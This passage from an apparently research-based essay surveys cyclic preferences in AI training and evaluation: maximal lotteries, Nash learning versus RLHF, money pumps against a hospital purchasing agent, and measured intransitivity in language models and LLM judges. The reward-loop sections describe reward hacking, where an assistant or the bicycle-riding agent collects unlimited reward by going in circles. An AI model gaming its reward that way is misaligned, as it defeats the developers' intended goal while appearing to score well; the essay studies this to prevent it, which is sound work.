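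Maximal lotteries can raise an option's probability when it loses support. Suppose a tenth of the patients, all of whom ranked A over B over C, move A to second place behind B. The share who prefer A to B falls from 80% to 70%, and the other two results stay the same. The maximal lottery becomes 25% A, 25% B and 50% C, so A's probability has gone up.

Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash solution responds more smoothly than RLHF to changes in the population. In their example, three nearly equal groups produce a cycle. A tiny change in the groups' sizes switches the reward-based system from always giving one response to always giving another, but barely changes the Nash solution. This is true within a cycle, but a small change that turns a cycle into a clear majority for one response can greatly change the Nash solution's probabilities.

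*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a small change in the mix of users greatly changes the lottery's choices. The lottery here chooses between AI models instead of responses. English-speaking users prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3, by 80% to 20% each time. Spanish speakers prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1 by the same margin. If 51% of users speak English and the rest speak Spanish, model 1 beats both others and the lottery always chooses it. If 49% speak English, model 3 narrowly beats model 1, and the lottery chooses models 1 and 3 about half the time each.

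Their remedy is a robust lottery, which maximises the worst win rate over a range of possible populations. They tested it on votes from LMArena, a website where users compare two models' answers, and grouped the votes by prompt language. The ordinary maximal lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the most robust one spread its choices across Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. On votes held back for testing, the robust lottery did better for the worst-served groups and slightly worse for the best-served. Its win rates on the original and held-back votes differed by about 2%, compared with 6% for the ordinary lottery.

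This is an improvement for users whose language is in the minority, but it has little to do with cycles. The ordinary lottery chose a single model, so no other model beat it in the pooled votes. The robust lottery helped because groups disagreed about which model was best.

### Do the reported gains come from modelling cycles?

Methods that can represent a cycle have an advantage in artificial problems built to contain one. Huang and colleagues built sets of four responses in which three form a cycle and the fourth beats them all. The models first learned to recognise the winner, which raised their accuracy from 50% to 75%, because they got the three pairs involving the winner right and guessed on the other three. They then learned the cycle and approached 100%. The version with only two numbers per response failed, as expected from the clock-face picture. The hybrid learned faster than a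 version with four numbers. Online DPO, which trains a system directly on comparisons under the Bradley-Terry formula, failed to converge in an artificial game by Tiapkin and colleagues that no set of scores could fit.

The results for real language tasks are much less clear. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise texts and used a larger model, PaLM 2, to compare the summaries. Their best version of Nash learning beat RLHF about 60% of the time, but other versions did no better than RLHF, and some did much worse. The two approaches also used different trained judges, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the objective from the quality of the judge. Munos and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration, not as evidence that their method is superior.

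Zhou and colleagues compared several algorithms that seek a Nash solution. Theirs beat the reference model about 77% of the time, compared with 73% for Munos's algorithm, and won 53% to 56% of direct comparisons with Munos's. Both algorithms aim at the same equilibrium, so the improvement must come from reaching it more efficiently.

They also report non-transitive behaviour in the preference model that served as their judge. An algorithm called MPO won 70% to 72% of comparisons against the reference model, slightly below the 73% for Munos's algorithm, but it beat Munos's algorithm in direct comparisons. These results fit a ranking with MPO first, Munos's algorithm second and the reference model third, so they don't form a cycle. At most, they are evidence against a formula that derives every win rate from one score per system.

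Even a true cycle among systems wouldn't show that anyone's preferences among responses are intransitive. Suppose a judge has a transitive ranking of nine responses, from 1 (worst) to 9 (best). One system picks at random from responses 2, 4 and 9, a second from 1, 6 and 8, and a third from 3, 5 and 7. The first system beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each five times in nine.

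The comparison by Tiapkin and colleagues is the most informative, because it includes a method that assumes transitive preferences. They trained versions of Gemma-3-4B, a small language model, and had a larger Gemma model judge the results:

| | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Nash Prox over Online DPO | 53.4% |
| Nash Prox over Online IPO | 56.3% |
| Online DPO over Online IPO | 52.8% |

Online IPO, which seeks a Nash solution by plain self-play, lost to Online DPO, which assumes Bradley-Terry and so cannot model cycles. Nash Prox differs from Online IPO mainly in the extra penalty that keeps training steady, so steadier training is a likelier cause of its success than the ability to model cycles.

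These methods can also require a lot of computation. Tiapkin and colleagues left out the algorithms of Munos and of Zhou because they estimated that the existing software would need about a thousand hours on a graphics processor for each setting.

Huang and colleagues tested their hybrid on RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick out the best of four responses:

| | Bradley-Terry | Vectors only (better of two sizes) | Hybrid (better of two sizes) |
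|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

The gains are small, and much of the test concerns facts, mathematics and safety, where cycles are probably rare. The larger model's accuracy rose from 64.6% to 68.4% on factual questions but fell from 64.5% to 60.1% on mathematics. Removing one of the hybrid's design features should have made it worse, but it raised one version's average by 0.6 points, nearly as much as the whole gain over Bradley-Terry. If the vectors represent only cycles, their average should be zero. Huang and colleagues found it well away from zero, and they accept that the vectors may carry some of the ordinary ranking.

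Training a language model with the hybrid gave better results than training with a Bradley-Terry judge. With Gemma-2B as the judge, the scores on Arena-Hard, a test with difficult prompts, were 46.8% and 40.9%. But the best version of the hybrid multiplied the transitive part by 1 + 1/√*t* and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√*t* in round *t*. The cyclic part therefore had no weight in the first round and weights of about 0.29 and 0.42 in the second and third, when the transitive part had weights of 1.71 and 1.58. Because the cyclic part had less weight than the transitive part in every round, the gain is poor evidence that the cycles were responsible.

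Developers can train a system on comparisons without giving each option a score, but the improvements so far seem to come more from steadier training and more flexible models than from modeling cyclic preferences. A better test would use prompts on which the same raters repeatedly prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. It would compare a reward model with a general preference model, using the same model size and learning algorithm for both.

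## Can a system trained on a circular target be exploited?

"Exploitable" has two meanings, and a system can be exploitable in one sense but not the other. In work on money pumps, an agent is exploitable if a series of offers leads it to pay for something it could have kept for free. In game theory, a strategy is exploitable if some rival does better than break even against it. A language model is exploitable in this second sense if people prefer some rival's responses to its own in more than half of comparisons.

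### Losing comparisons and losing money

Zhou and colleagues measure exploitability in the game-theory sense with the duality gap, which is the highest win rate any rival can get against the system minus the lowest win rate the system can get against any rival. In the patients' example, 80% prefer reply A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. A system that always sends A has a gap of 20 percentage points, because C wins 60% of comparisons against it and leaves it with 40%. Sending each reply a third of the time reduces the gap to about 13 points. The maximal lottery, which sends A 20% of the time, B 20% and C 60%, has a gap of zero.

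Training usually leaves the system somewhat exploitable. With the penalty for moving away from the reference model set at 0.1, as in the earlier example, a rival that always sends C beats the system 52% of the time. Zhou and colleagues also note that several self-play methods converge only when the versions produced during training are averaged. The last version, which is the one developers would release, may therefore still lose to some rival.

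None of this involves trade. Economists use money pump indices to measure exploitation through trade. These indices estimate how much money an adversary could extract from someone whose purchases are inconsistent (Andrews, *Revealed Rationality*, 2026).

A system can have either kind of safety without the other. Suppose a system always sends A because A has the highest score, and would also use its scores to decide whether to accept a swap. Nobody can pump it, because ranking options by a single score rules out a circle, but A loses to C in 60% of comparisons. An agent that holds the maximal lottery can be pumped, even though no alternative beats the lottery in more than half of comparisons.

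### What happens after the draw

Suppose an AI agent buys supplies for a hospital and can have one of three contracts. It prefers A to B with a strength of 60, B to C with a strength of 20, and C to A with a strength of 20. These are the margins from the patients' example, but here they are a single agent's preferences. The agent holds a ticket for the maximal lottery, which ties with every contract and every other lottery. It therefore refuses any swap that costs money, because it would be paying for something it doesn't prefer to its ticket.

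The lottery protects the agent only until the draw, which gives it contract A. The agent prefers C to A, so trading can begin as it did with the dean, and after three $20 swaps the agent has contract A again.

An agent that looks ahead would stop after one swap, as the job candidate did. But foresight creates a new problem before the draw. In a case from *Money-Pump Arguments*, described earlier, a ticket holder pays $20 to be left alone because a trader will otherwise sell them a $40 swap once they know what they have won. The holder of a maximal lottery is in the same position. If the agent expects to swap A for C, B for A and C for B, its chances of ending up with each are 20% for A, 60% for B and 20% for C. The maximal lottery ties with that mixture too, so the agent pays $20 to keep its ticket rather than $40 for a swap that gains it nothing.

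*Money pumping*, a post on the forum LessWrong, classifies pumps by whether a lottery is drawn during the trades. A strong pump returns the agent to exactly where it started without a lottery being drawn, so the trader can repeat it immediately. The three swaps that begin with contract A are a strong pump. A weak pump leaves the agent with whatever it would have had without trading, but a lottery is drawn during the trades, so the trader needs a new one each time.

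Our purchasing agent is open to weak pumps as well. Suppose it holds a ticket that depends on a coin toss, and the trader offers a different one:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's ticket | B | C |
| The trader's ticket | C | A |

Fishburn's theory compares the tickets by averaging the scores for the four possible pairings of their prizes. C against B scores −20, C against C scores 0, A against B scores +60, and A against C scores −20. The average is +5 in favor of the trader's ticket, so the agent pays a small fee for it. If the coin lands heads, the agent gets C and pays again to swap it for B. If it lands tails, the agent gets A and pays again to swap it for C. Either way, the agent has paid two fees for the prize its first ticket would have given it. The post traces strong pumps to failures of transitivity and weak pumps to failures of independence, and Fishburn's theory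 gives up both axioms. Foresight does help in this case, since an agent that foresaw the second trade would refuse the first.

The simplest protection is to treat the draw as final. If A is drawn, the agent keeps A even though it prefers C. This is resolute choice again, and it is just as awkward for an agent that thinks all its preferences are correct. It is much less awkward for a system that serves a group. The system has no preference of its own to act against, and although most patients would welcome a change from A to C, most would then welcome a change from C to B.

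Memory can also help, but how much depends on the rule the agent follows. If the agent only refuses to buy back a contract it has given up, the trader can still take it from A to C to B. It then has B and has paid $40, although its strongest preference is for A over B. The earlier rule against taking anything worse than an option already given up works better here. After swapping A for C, the agent can't take B, so it ends with C and has paid $20.

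A system that has no power to trade needs neither rule. A chatbot that sends a patient one reply has nothing to trade and no money to lose, but the hospital's purchasing agent can trade, and any money it loses belongs to the hospital. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) makes the general point about delegation that if a model's choices cycle, the other party can take wealth from whoever the model is acting for.

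All these examples assume that the agent chooses by the same preferences that define its lottery. Nash learning trains a language model to produce responses in certain proportions, a different skill from deciding whether to accept a swap. A model trained this way might keep whatever it drew, so developers would have to test how it trades separately.

A trader also needs a price that the agent is willing to pay. *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* objects that some preferences may be too weak for the agent to accept even a tiny chance of having to pay, because no physical device can produce events of arbitrarily low probability. The post concedes that such an agent would be almost indistinguishable from an indifferent one. A reader's comment adds that it would still go round the circle any number of times if the swaps were free. This cycling may be harmless unless the agent's developers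 reward it for every step.

### A reward for going in circles

A system trained on a circular target can exploit that target without a trader being involved. Suppose developers train an assistant to improve its own drafts, giving it a reward of 1 each time a judge prefers the new draft to the one it replaces. The judge prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B. The assistant can then go from A to C to B and back to A, earning 3 on every lap. After a hundred laps it has earned 300 and has the draft it started with, whereas stopping at C would have earned 1.

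Making later rewards count for less doesn't solve this. If each reward is worth 99% of the one before, endless laps are still worth 100 times the first reward.

Paying for the change in a score does remove the loop. If *r* is the score, a lap earns

[*r*(C) − *r*(A)] + [*r*(B) − *r*(C)] + [*r*(A) − *r*(B)] = 0

because every score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. With the scores from the uneven sample earlier, 0.23 for A, 0 for C and −0.23 for B, the three steps earn −0.23, −0.23 and +0.46.

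Even if the judge's ranking is transitive, an assistant may still be able to gain reward by going in circles. Suppose the judge ranks A over C over B, and the assistant gains 1 for each improvement and loses 1 for each worsening. It loses 1 by going from A to B, then gains 2 by returning to A through C, so each lap earns it 1. To prevent this, the penalty for going from A to B must equal the total reward for the two steps back.

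*ViStep-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents for long visual tasks, proves in general that a reward for moving between states totals zero around every loop if and only if it is a difference of scores. The cancellation above shows that differences of scores total zero around every loop. To prove the converse, we define each draft's score as the reward for moving to it from A. Staying at A is a loop, so A's score is zero. Going from A to B and back must total zero, so the reward for returning is minus B's score. The loop from A to C to B to A must also total zero, so the reward for moving from C to B must be B's score minus C's.

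So if the judge's verdicts form a circle, a reward that is positive for every improvement cannot total zero around the loop. If the assistant earns the patients' margin for each change, going from A to C to B and back to A earns it 20 + 20 + 60 = 100. In the previous section's split, the transitive parts of these margins are −13.3, −13.3 and 26.7, which cancel out, and the cyclic parts are 33.3 each, so the whole 100 comes from the cyclic parts.

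Loops that pay were a known fault in reinforcement learning long before language models. Developers often add extra rewards to guide a system towards a distant goal, which is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that the extra reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged if it has the form

*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

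Here *s* is the current state, *s*′ is the next one, Φ gives every state a score called its potential, and γ is the discount on future rewards. Without discounting, the extra reward along any route is the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. All routes between the same two states therefore get the same extra reward, so it can't change which route is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other extra reward can lead to worse behaviour unless one knows more about the task. Wiewiora (2003) describes the guarantee as meaning that shaping with a potential never makes it worthwhile to go round a cycle of states.

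*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, illustrates this with a bicycle. Every move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and the developer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward then earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the rider can gain 1 point each time it goes forward and back, and can repeat this forever. If a move back also loses the 3 added points, the pair of moves loses 2, as two wasted moves should. The slides quote a real case from 1998, in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a learning agent for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. It drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

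The bicycle task differs from the circular judge because it had a real goal, and the theorem shows how to add guidance without changing that goal. If the judge's verdicts are themselves the goal, there is no underlying reward to preserve. Developers can then conclude from the theorem that they need scores to avoid the loop, but not which scores to use.

A loop can also appear by accident when developers learn a reward from human preferences, even if nobody's judgements are circular. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) explains how this affects tasks where each action has a predictable result. If the learned reward has any loop with a positive total, the best policy never finishes the task, because it can collect unlimited reward by repeating the loop. If every loop has a negative total, the best policy does finish.

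Developers can keep a circular judge and still avoid the loop if they compare only the final draft with the first instead of rewarding each change. Going from A to C then earns 1, and going around the loop again adds nothing. But a user who pasted C into a new conversation and asked for an improvement would get B, and doing the same with B would return A.

Alternatively, they can compare the assistant's drafts with a rival's, as Nash learning does. An assistant that cycled through the drafts would spend a third of its time on each, and it would lose to a rival that stayed with A. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) applies pairwise comparison to tasks with many steps by replacing the reward for one situation with a margin between two situations. Ordinary rewards are the special case in which the margin is a difference of rewards. The margin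 takes another form in the paper's example of a robot judged on position, speed and stability by a majority rule like Muñoz's. The danger of exploitation in this way therefore comes from rewarding a system every time it moves to something the judge prefers, not from circular judgements by themselves.

### Do language models have to choose in circles?

A system's choices might be circular even if its training judgements were not. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that this is inevitable for language models because of how they produce text. A language model gives each possible next word a probability. Suppose someone asks a model to choose between two actions, and its probabilities reflect uncertainty about how to rank three:

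| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4 to the ranking A > B > C and 0.2 to each of B > C > A, C > A > B, and C > B > A. Its probability of choosing A over B is the total for the rankings that put A above B, which is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. In the same way, it chooses B over C with probability 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and C over A with probability 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6. If the model always gives its most likely answer, it chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, so someone can charge it a small price for each swap. This is Condorcet's paradox, with the model's possible rankings in place of voters.

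The argument assumes that the model gives the most likely answer and that its probabilities are what Goldstein calls semantically coherent, meaning that they follow from the meaning of the questions. For example, "yes" to "is A true?" must be exactly as likely as "no" to "is A not true?". In the table, all three answers must come from a single set of probabilities for the rankings. The model must also be uncertain enough among rankings. Goldstein expects this because models learn to predict varied text and training penalises extreme predictions.

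Even all this doesn't guarantee a circle. In the earlier population where A, B and C have weights of 4, 2 and 1, all six rankings have some probability and the pairwise probabilities are semantically coherent, yet the most likely answers are transitive. The extent of the problem depends on whether the likely rankings conflict, as Goldstein accepts. A circle is therefore a real possibility, but the architecture doesn't guarantee one, contrary to what the paper claims.

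Goldstein also argues that choosing the most likely words differs from choosing the most valuable action, because probabilities don't have the structure of expected value. Buchanan and Foster show how the two can match. A language model scores each possible next word and turns the scores into probabilities with the same kind of formula as the Bradley-Terry model, so a higher-scoring answer is always more likely. If answers A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0, the model chooses A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% and A over C 88%.

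This works only if an option keeps the same score from one question to the next. Buchanan and Foster found that changing an option's position in a menu could change its score, although the models' choices between investments were almost perfectly transitive. Next-word prediction allows scores to stay the same but doesn't guarantee it. Goldstein mentions models of this kind, in which better actions are more likely, but leaves them for later work.

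Some language models seem to contain several rankings, as Goldstein supposes in the table. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Across the tasks, a mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking with random errors.

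The same results are evidence against the idea that next-word predictors inevitably have circular preferences. For the car dilemmas, Chawla and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices reflected the equivalent of 4.9 rankings, while Gemma 4 31B's reflected one. Gemma 4's choices also reflected one ranking for populations and half-lives, and about three for jokes. Both models are next-word predictors, so the difference must come from something else, such as their training.

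A model could escape the argument by giving up semantic coherence. For example, it might treat its choices between A and B and between B and C as settled, yet answer with near certainty that it prefers A to C. Goldstein replies that this would make it worse at predicting text. That is a fair point about the first stage of training, but in later stages developers reward good answers instead of accurate predictions. A model can also write out its reasons and score the options before it answers, which may make one answer almost certain. Andrews cites a 2026 study by Tak and colleagues in which models that used more reasoning followed the axioms of expected utility much more closely.

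Chatbots often pick an answer at random according to its probability instead of always giving the most likely one. Goldstein thinks this makes things worse, because a model then risks inconsistency whenever two rankings both have some probability. With the probabilities in the table, the chance that a model accepts all three swaps at the first offer is 0.6³, or about 22%. But the trader loses nothing when the model refuses, and can ask again. If the answers are independent, the trader needs five offers on average to complete all three swaps.

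The same trick works, more slowly, against a model that has a clear ranking but sometimes gives the wrong answer. An easy fix is to have that model answer each question many times and use the majority answer. Doing this with the model in the table would only make it follow the circle more reliably.

Making a model's notion of "better" transitive would not protect it from every sure loss, because inconsistent beliefs can also cause one. Goldstein makes a parallel argument about forecasts. Suppose A and B can't both happen. A model might give A a probability of 30%, B 40%, and "A or B" 30%, because each is its most probable answer to a separate question. It would then pay $30 for a bet that pays $100 if A happens and $40 for the same bet on B, and sell the same bet on "A or B" for $30. Whatever happens, it loses $40. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculated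 the largest guaranteed profit of this kind from models' forecasts of stock returns and found substantial incoherence, which irrelevant details in the question could increase tenfold.

### One conversation or many

Goldstein's argument applies when someone puts each question to the model separately. In a single conversation, the model's earlier answers are part of the text it responds to. After choosing A over B and B over C, it can stay consistent by choosing A over C. Goldstein compares this to resolute choice and suggests that each conversation may have a coherent agent, even if the model as a whole is not one.

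That coherence depends on which questions come first. With the probabilities in Goldstein's table, a model that gives its most likely answer to two questions and then stays consistent could end up with any of three rankings:

| First two questions | Answers | Ranking for the rest of the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| A or B? B or C? | A, B | A, B, C |
| B or C? C or A? | B, C | B, C, A |
| C or A? A or B? | C, A | C, A, B |

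The model's preferences are transitive within each conversation but circular across conversations, as with Alan, Betty and Chico. A trader who opens a new conversation for every swap can therefore take the model round the circle. The hospital's purchasing agent would have the same weakness if it handled each offer in a new conversation but paid from one account. To protect it, developers would have to give every conversation a record of earlier trades and a rule for using it. Goldstein suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources away from AI systems that turned against them, though a system that kept such a record could escape the simplest pumps.

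## How transitive are the preferences of current AI systems?

In the best-known test, published in February 2025, Mazeika and colleagues studied how 23 language models choose between possible states of the world. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, whereas answering at random would produce 25%. Later tests found more cycles, partly because their questions were harder and partly because they counted cycles differently. These results don't settle Goldstein's prediction that language models must sometimes make cyclic choices, because a low rate of cycles is compatible with it.

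### Choosing between states of the world

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Each prompt gives the model two of them as options, and the model may answer only with a letter. The researchers usually repeat each prompt ten times, and they present each pair in both orders. They measure how strongly the model prefers an option by the share of all these answers that choose it.

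Because 500 states form 124,750 pairs, they use an algorithm to pick the pairs whose order is still unclear and ask only about those. They then draw random triples from the results and compute the probability of a cycle.

They also check whether scores can predict the choices. They give each state a bell curve of possible utilities, with its own average and spread, and fit these curves to some of the answers. The larger the model, the better the curves predict the remaining answers. This is good evidence that one ranking captures most of a large model's choices, but the choices it fails to predict could easily include a few circular preferences.

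The most capable models in the test included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, all from 2024.

### Wording, order and forced choice

Answers could depend on how the questions are asked, so Mazeika and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with rephrased questions, with different labels, and in the middle of long software logs. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly, which indicates that the overall ranking doesn't depend much on how the questions are asked. The correlation is weaker evidence about cycles, because two long lists of utilities can correlate strongly even if many close pairs change order, and a single changed pair can create or remove a cycle.

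The order of the options matters more. Asked to choose between a car and $3,000, GPT-4o picked whichever came first. In either order, it always chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model picks the first option when it is indifferent but has to choose. In support, they show that utilities fit the model's choices much better when the results are averaged over both orders, so that always picking the first option counts as choosing each option 50% of the time.

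That is a plausible reading, but a forced choice can't distinguish indifference from a gap in the ranking. Gustafsson's test would help. If GPT-4o considered the car and $3,000 equally good, it should take $3,100 over the car in either order. If it still picked whichever came first, it might not rank the two, or it might just ignore small sums.

Averaging also obscures what a user or trader gets, which is one answer to one version of the question. If GPT-4o traded the way it answered, someone could list the money first to get the car, then list the car first to sell it back, and keep a small fee each time, even though its average preferences would contain no cycle.

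*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an average can hide. The researchers gave five models pairs of short stories and asked which was morally worse. Each story breaks one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority or sanctity. Seven principles make 21 pairs. The researchers used six sets of stories, ranging from most to least severe, and showed each pair in both orders, so each model made 12 sets of 21 choices. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model instead of asking many times.

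| | Sets that fit one ranking | Sets that fit it with at least 90% probability on every pair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All five models | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 |

The other three models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick.

A failure rate of 40% and a cycle rate below 1% may reflect similar levels of intransitivity, because each set contains 35 triples and one cycle is enough to fail it. The 24 failed sets each contain at least one cycle, so cycles make up at least 1.1% of all triples. A model that chose at random between the options in each pair would pass only about one set in 400.

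The effect of order is harder to excuse. Reversing the two stories changed the ranking, or where it failed, in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok ranked harm to someone's body as the worst violation, but ranked it second from last when the stories were swapped.

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 sets. This gave four of the five models a transitive ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same, with physical care at the top and loyalty at or near the bottom. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the single sets. Suppose a model prefers A to B and B to C 70% of the time, whatever the order. If it prefers C to A 60% of the time in one order and 20% in the other, the first order gives a cycle, but the average gives the ranking A, B, C. Averaging didn't make Llama 4's choices transitive. Its averaged choices contained 11 cycles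 in 35 triples, compared with the nine or so expected from coin tosses.

This criticism applies only partly to Mazeika and colleagues. They averaged over the order of the options, which is reasonable if order is just noise, but they didn't treat different stories as the same option. Their 1% figure therefore describes the averaged preferences fairly but probably understates intransitivity among individual answers.

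Chawla and colleagues dispute the assumption that a single ranking lies behind the noise. Using the comparisons described earlier, which covered all 1,225 pairs of 50 items for each task, they tested for strong stochastic transitivity. This requires that if a model usually picks A over B and B over C, it picks A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models broke this rule more often than equal noise around a single ranking would explain, even when the wording and order stayed fixed.

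The rule is much stricter than a ban on cycles. A model that picks A over B and B over C 90% of the time, but A over C only 85% of the time, breaks it without any cycle. A model with a single ranking can also break it if some options' utilities are noisier than others, which is possible with the bell curves Mazeika and colleagues use. For example, if A's utility has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, while B and C have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1, then B beats C almost always but A beats C only 75% of the time. The result is therefore good evidence against the simplest models of noise, but weaker evidence against the utilities in Mazeika and colleagues' paper.

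Some of these inconsistencies clearly have nothing to do with value. City populations have a true order, yet DeepSeek-R1 14B seemed to switch between ranking Denver third and 41st among the 50 cities. Triples that included Denver broke the strong rule 13.8% of the time, compared with 5.7% on average. A circle in a model's moral judgements might have a similar cause.

### AI systems as judges

Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of others. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested two such judges on AlpacaEval, a set of varied instructions with answers from many models. They showed each pair of answers in both orders, twice each, and averaged the judge's probabilities. Their hard measure is the percentage of instructions on which the verdicts about three models' answers break transitivity:

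| Three models compared | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between all three | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| First clearly ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| First two close, third clearly behind | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

The stronger judge did worst where the answers were hardest to tell apart. The weaker judge was not far from coin-tossing everywhere.

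If a judge always prefers A to B and B to C, the hard measure counts the same violation whether the judge prefers A to C 49% of the time or never. Xu and colleagues therefore add a soft measure. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula to predict each of the three preference probabilities from the other two, then averages how far the predictions are from the judge's actual probabilities. On this measure, where zero is a perfect fit, GPT-4-Turbo scored between 0.11 and 0.14, and GPT-3.5-Turbo about 0.26. But a judge with a transitive ranking will also score above zero if the strengths of its preferences don't follow the formula.

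Much of the intransitivity came from the order in which the judge saw the answers. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, swapping the answers reversed at least one verdict on more than 96% of instructions. With GPT-4-Turbo, averaging both orders cut violations by 17% to 44% compared with putting the answers in random order. Some violations remained even on instructions where no verdict changed with the order, so order can't explain all of them. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge also switches criteria between comparisons, as the doctor with three replies might do.

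Attempts to fix this with better prompts had mixed results. A checklist helped a little. Asking the judge to reason step by step made it less sensitive to position but increased the number of violations. Letting it declare a tie also increased violations.

These violations affect leaderboards. AlpacaEval ranks models by how often they beat one fixed baseline model. When Xu and colleagues let each of 20 models serve as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. They found no cycle in the overall win rates, but the rates were still inconsistent. For example, GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, so we would expect both to beat Claude 3 Opus equally often, but GPT-4o won 68% of the time and GPT-4-Turbo won 72%. Differences this small can reorder models of similar quality.

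Their remedy is to compare every model with every other and fit Bradley-Terry scores to the results. With a correction for answer length, this raised the rank correlation with human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%. The verdicts still contain cycles, but the ranking no longer depends on comparisons with a single model.

Rates of intransitivity differ a lot between judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences about long answers to questions, reports that GPT-4o violated transitivity in 4.7% of the triples tested, Llama 4 in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 in 15.3%. The usual count, which includes all triples, would give lower figures, because this test excludes triples in which the first two verdicts don't form a chain. For example, if a judge prefers B to both A and C, the third comparison can't break transitivity. Every cycle passes this filter, but only about a third of transitive triples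 do if the answers come in random order. A cycle rate of 1% among all triples would therefore be reported as about 3%.

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest figure in this literature, a non-transitivity of 68% for the judge Qwen2.5-Max. This is the share of *answers* that belong to a circular group, in which a chain of wins and ties leads from every answer to every other. The share can be high even when nearly all of a judge's verdicts are consistent. Suppose a judge ranks 14 answers consistently, except that it prefers the last to the first. Only one of its 91 verdicts is out of line and only 3% of triples form a cycle, but all 14 answers belong to a circular group.

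Ties inflate the figure too. Yu and colleagues record a tie whenever the verdict changes with the order in which the answers are presented. If A beats B and both tie with C, all three count as circular, although there is no cycle of strict preferences.

ELSPR cleans training data. Within each circular group, it ranks the answers by how many comparisons they won and discards the verdicts that contradict that ranking. This removed about a fifth of the data. Models trained on the rest had 50.5% of answers in circular groups, compared with 64.3% for models trained on all the data. Agreement with human judges rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A filter can therefore make a judge much more consistent but only slightly more accurate, as one would expect if many of the discarded verdicts compared answers of nearly equal quality.

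### Money, risk and irrelevant details

Models' preferences are most transitive when the options are described by a few clear numbers. In June 2026, Buchanan and Foster asked 12 models to choose between investments described by their expected return and risk. The transitivity test used 1,080 prompts for each open-weight model, enough to show every pair in 180 triples in both orders. It counts only triples whose first two choices form a chain, such as A over B and B over C. In 11 of the 12 models, the third choice agreed with the chain (A over C) at least 95.7% of the time, and in four it always did. The exception was Claude 4.5 Haiku, at 85.7%.

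All 12 models always favoured an investment with a higher return and a lower risk. But their choices were also affected by things that shouldn't matter. When both options were the same investment, Gemma 4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet each almost always chose the same letter. Adding a third investment, worse than both of the others on return and risk, also changed how strongly the models preferred one of the original two. On a scale where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B (a change in the odds of about 17%) down to 0.12 for Gemma 4 (a change of about fifteenfold).

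On Temkin's Essentially Comparative View, a third option can properly change how two others compare, but only if there is a reason it matters, such as a person it would benefit. An investment that is worse in every respect gives no such reason, so the change here looks like an error. The preferences stayed transitive because the change mostly affected their strength, not their direction.

The different ways of counting make a table of raw rates misleading unless it also says what a coin-tosser would score:

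| | What counts as a failure | Result | Coin-tossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | A cycle in a random triple | Below 1% (largest models) | 25% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | A cycle, given that two verdicts form a chain | 5% to 15% | 50% |
| Buchanan and Foster | A cycle, given that two choices form a chain | 0% to 14% | 50% |
| Wasson and colleagues | Any cycle among seven principles | 40% | 99.8% |
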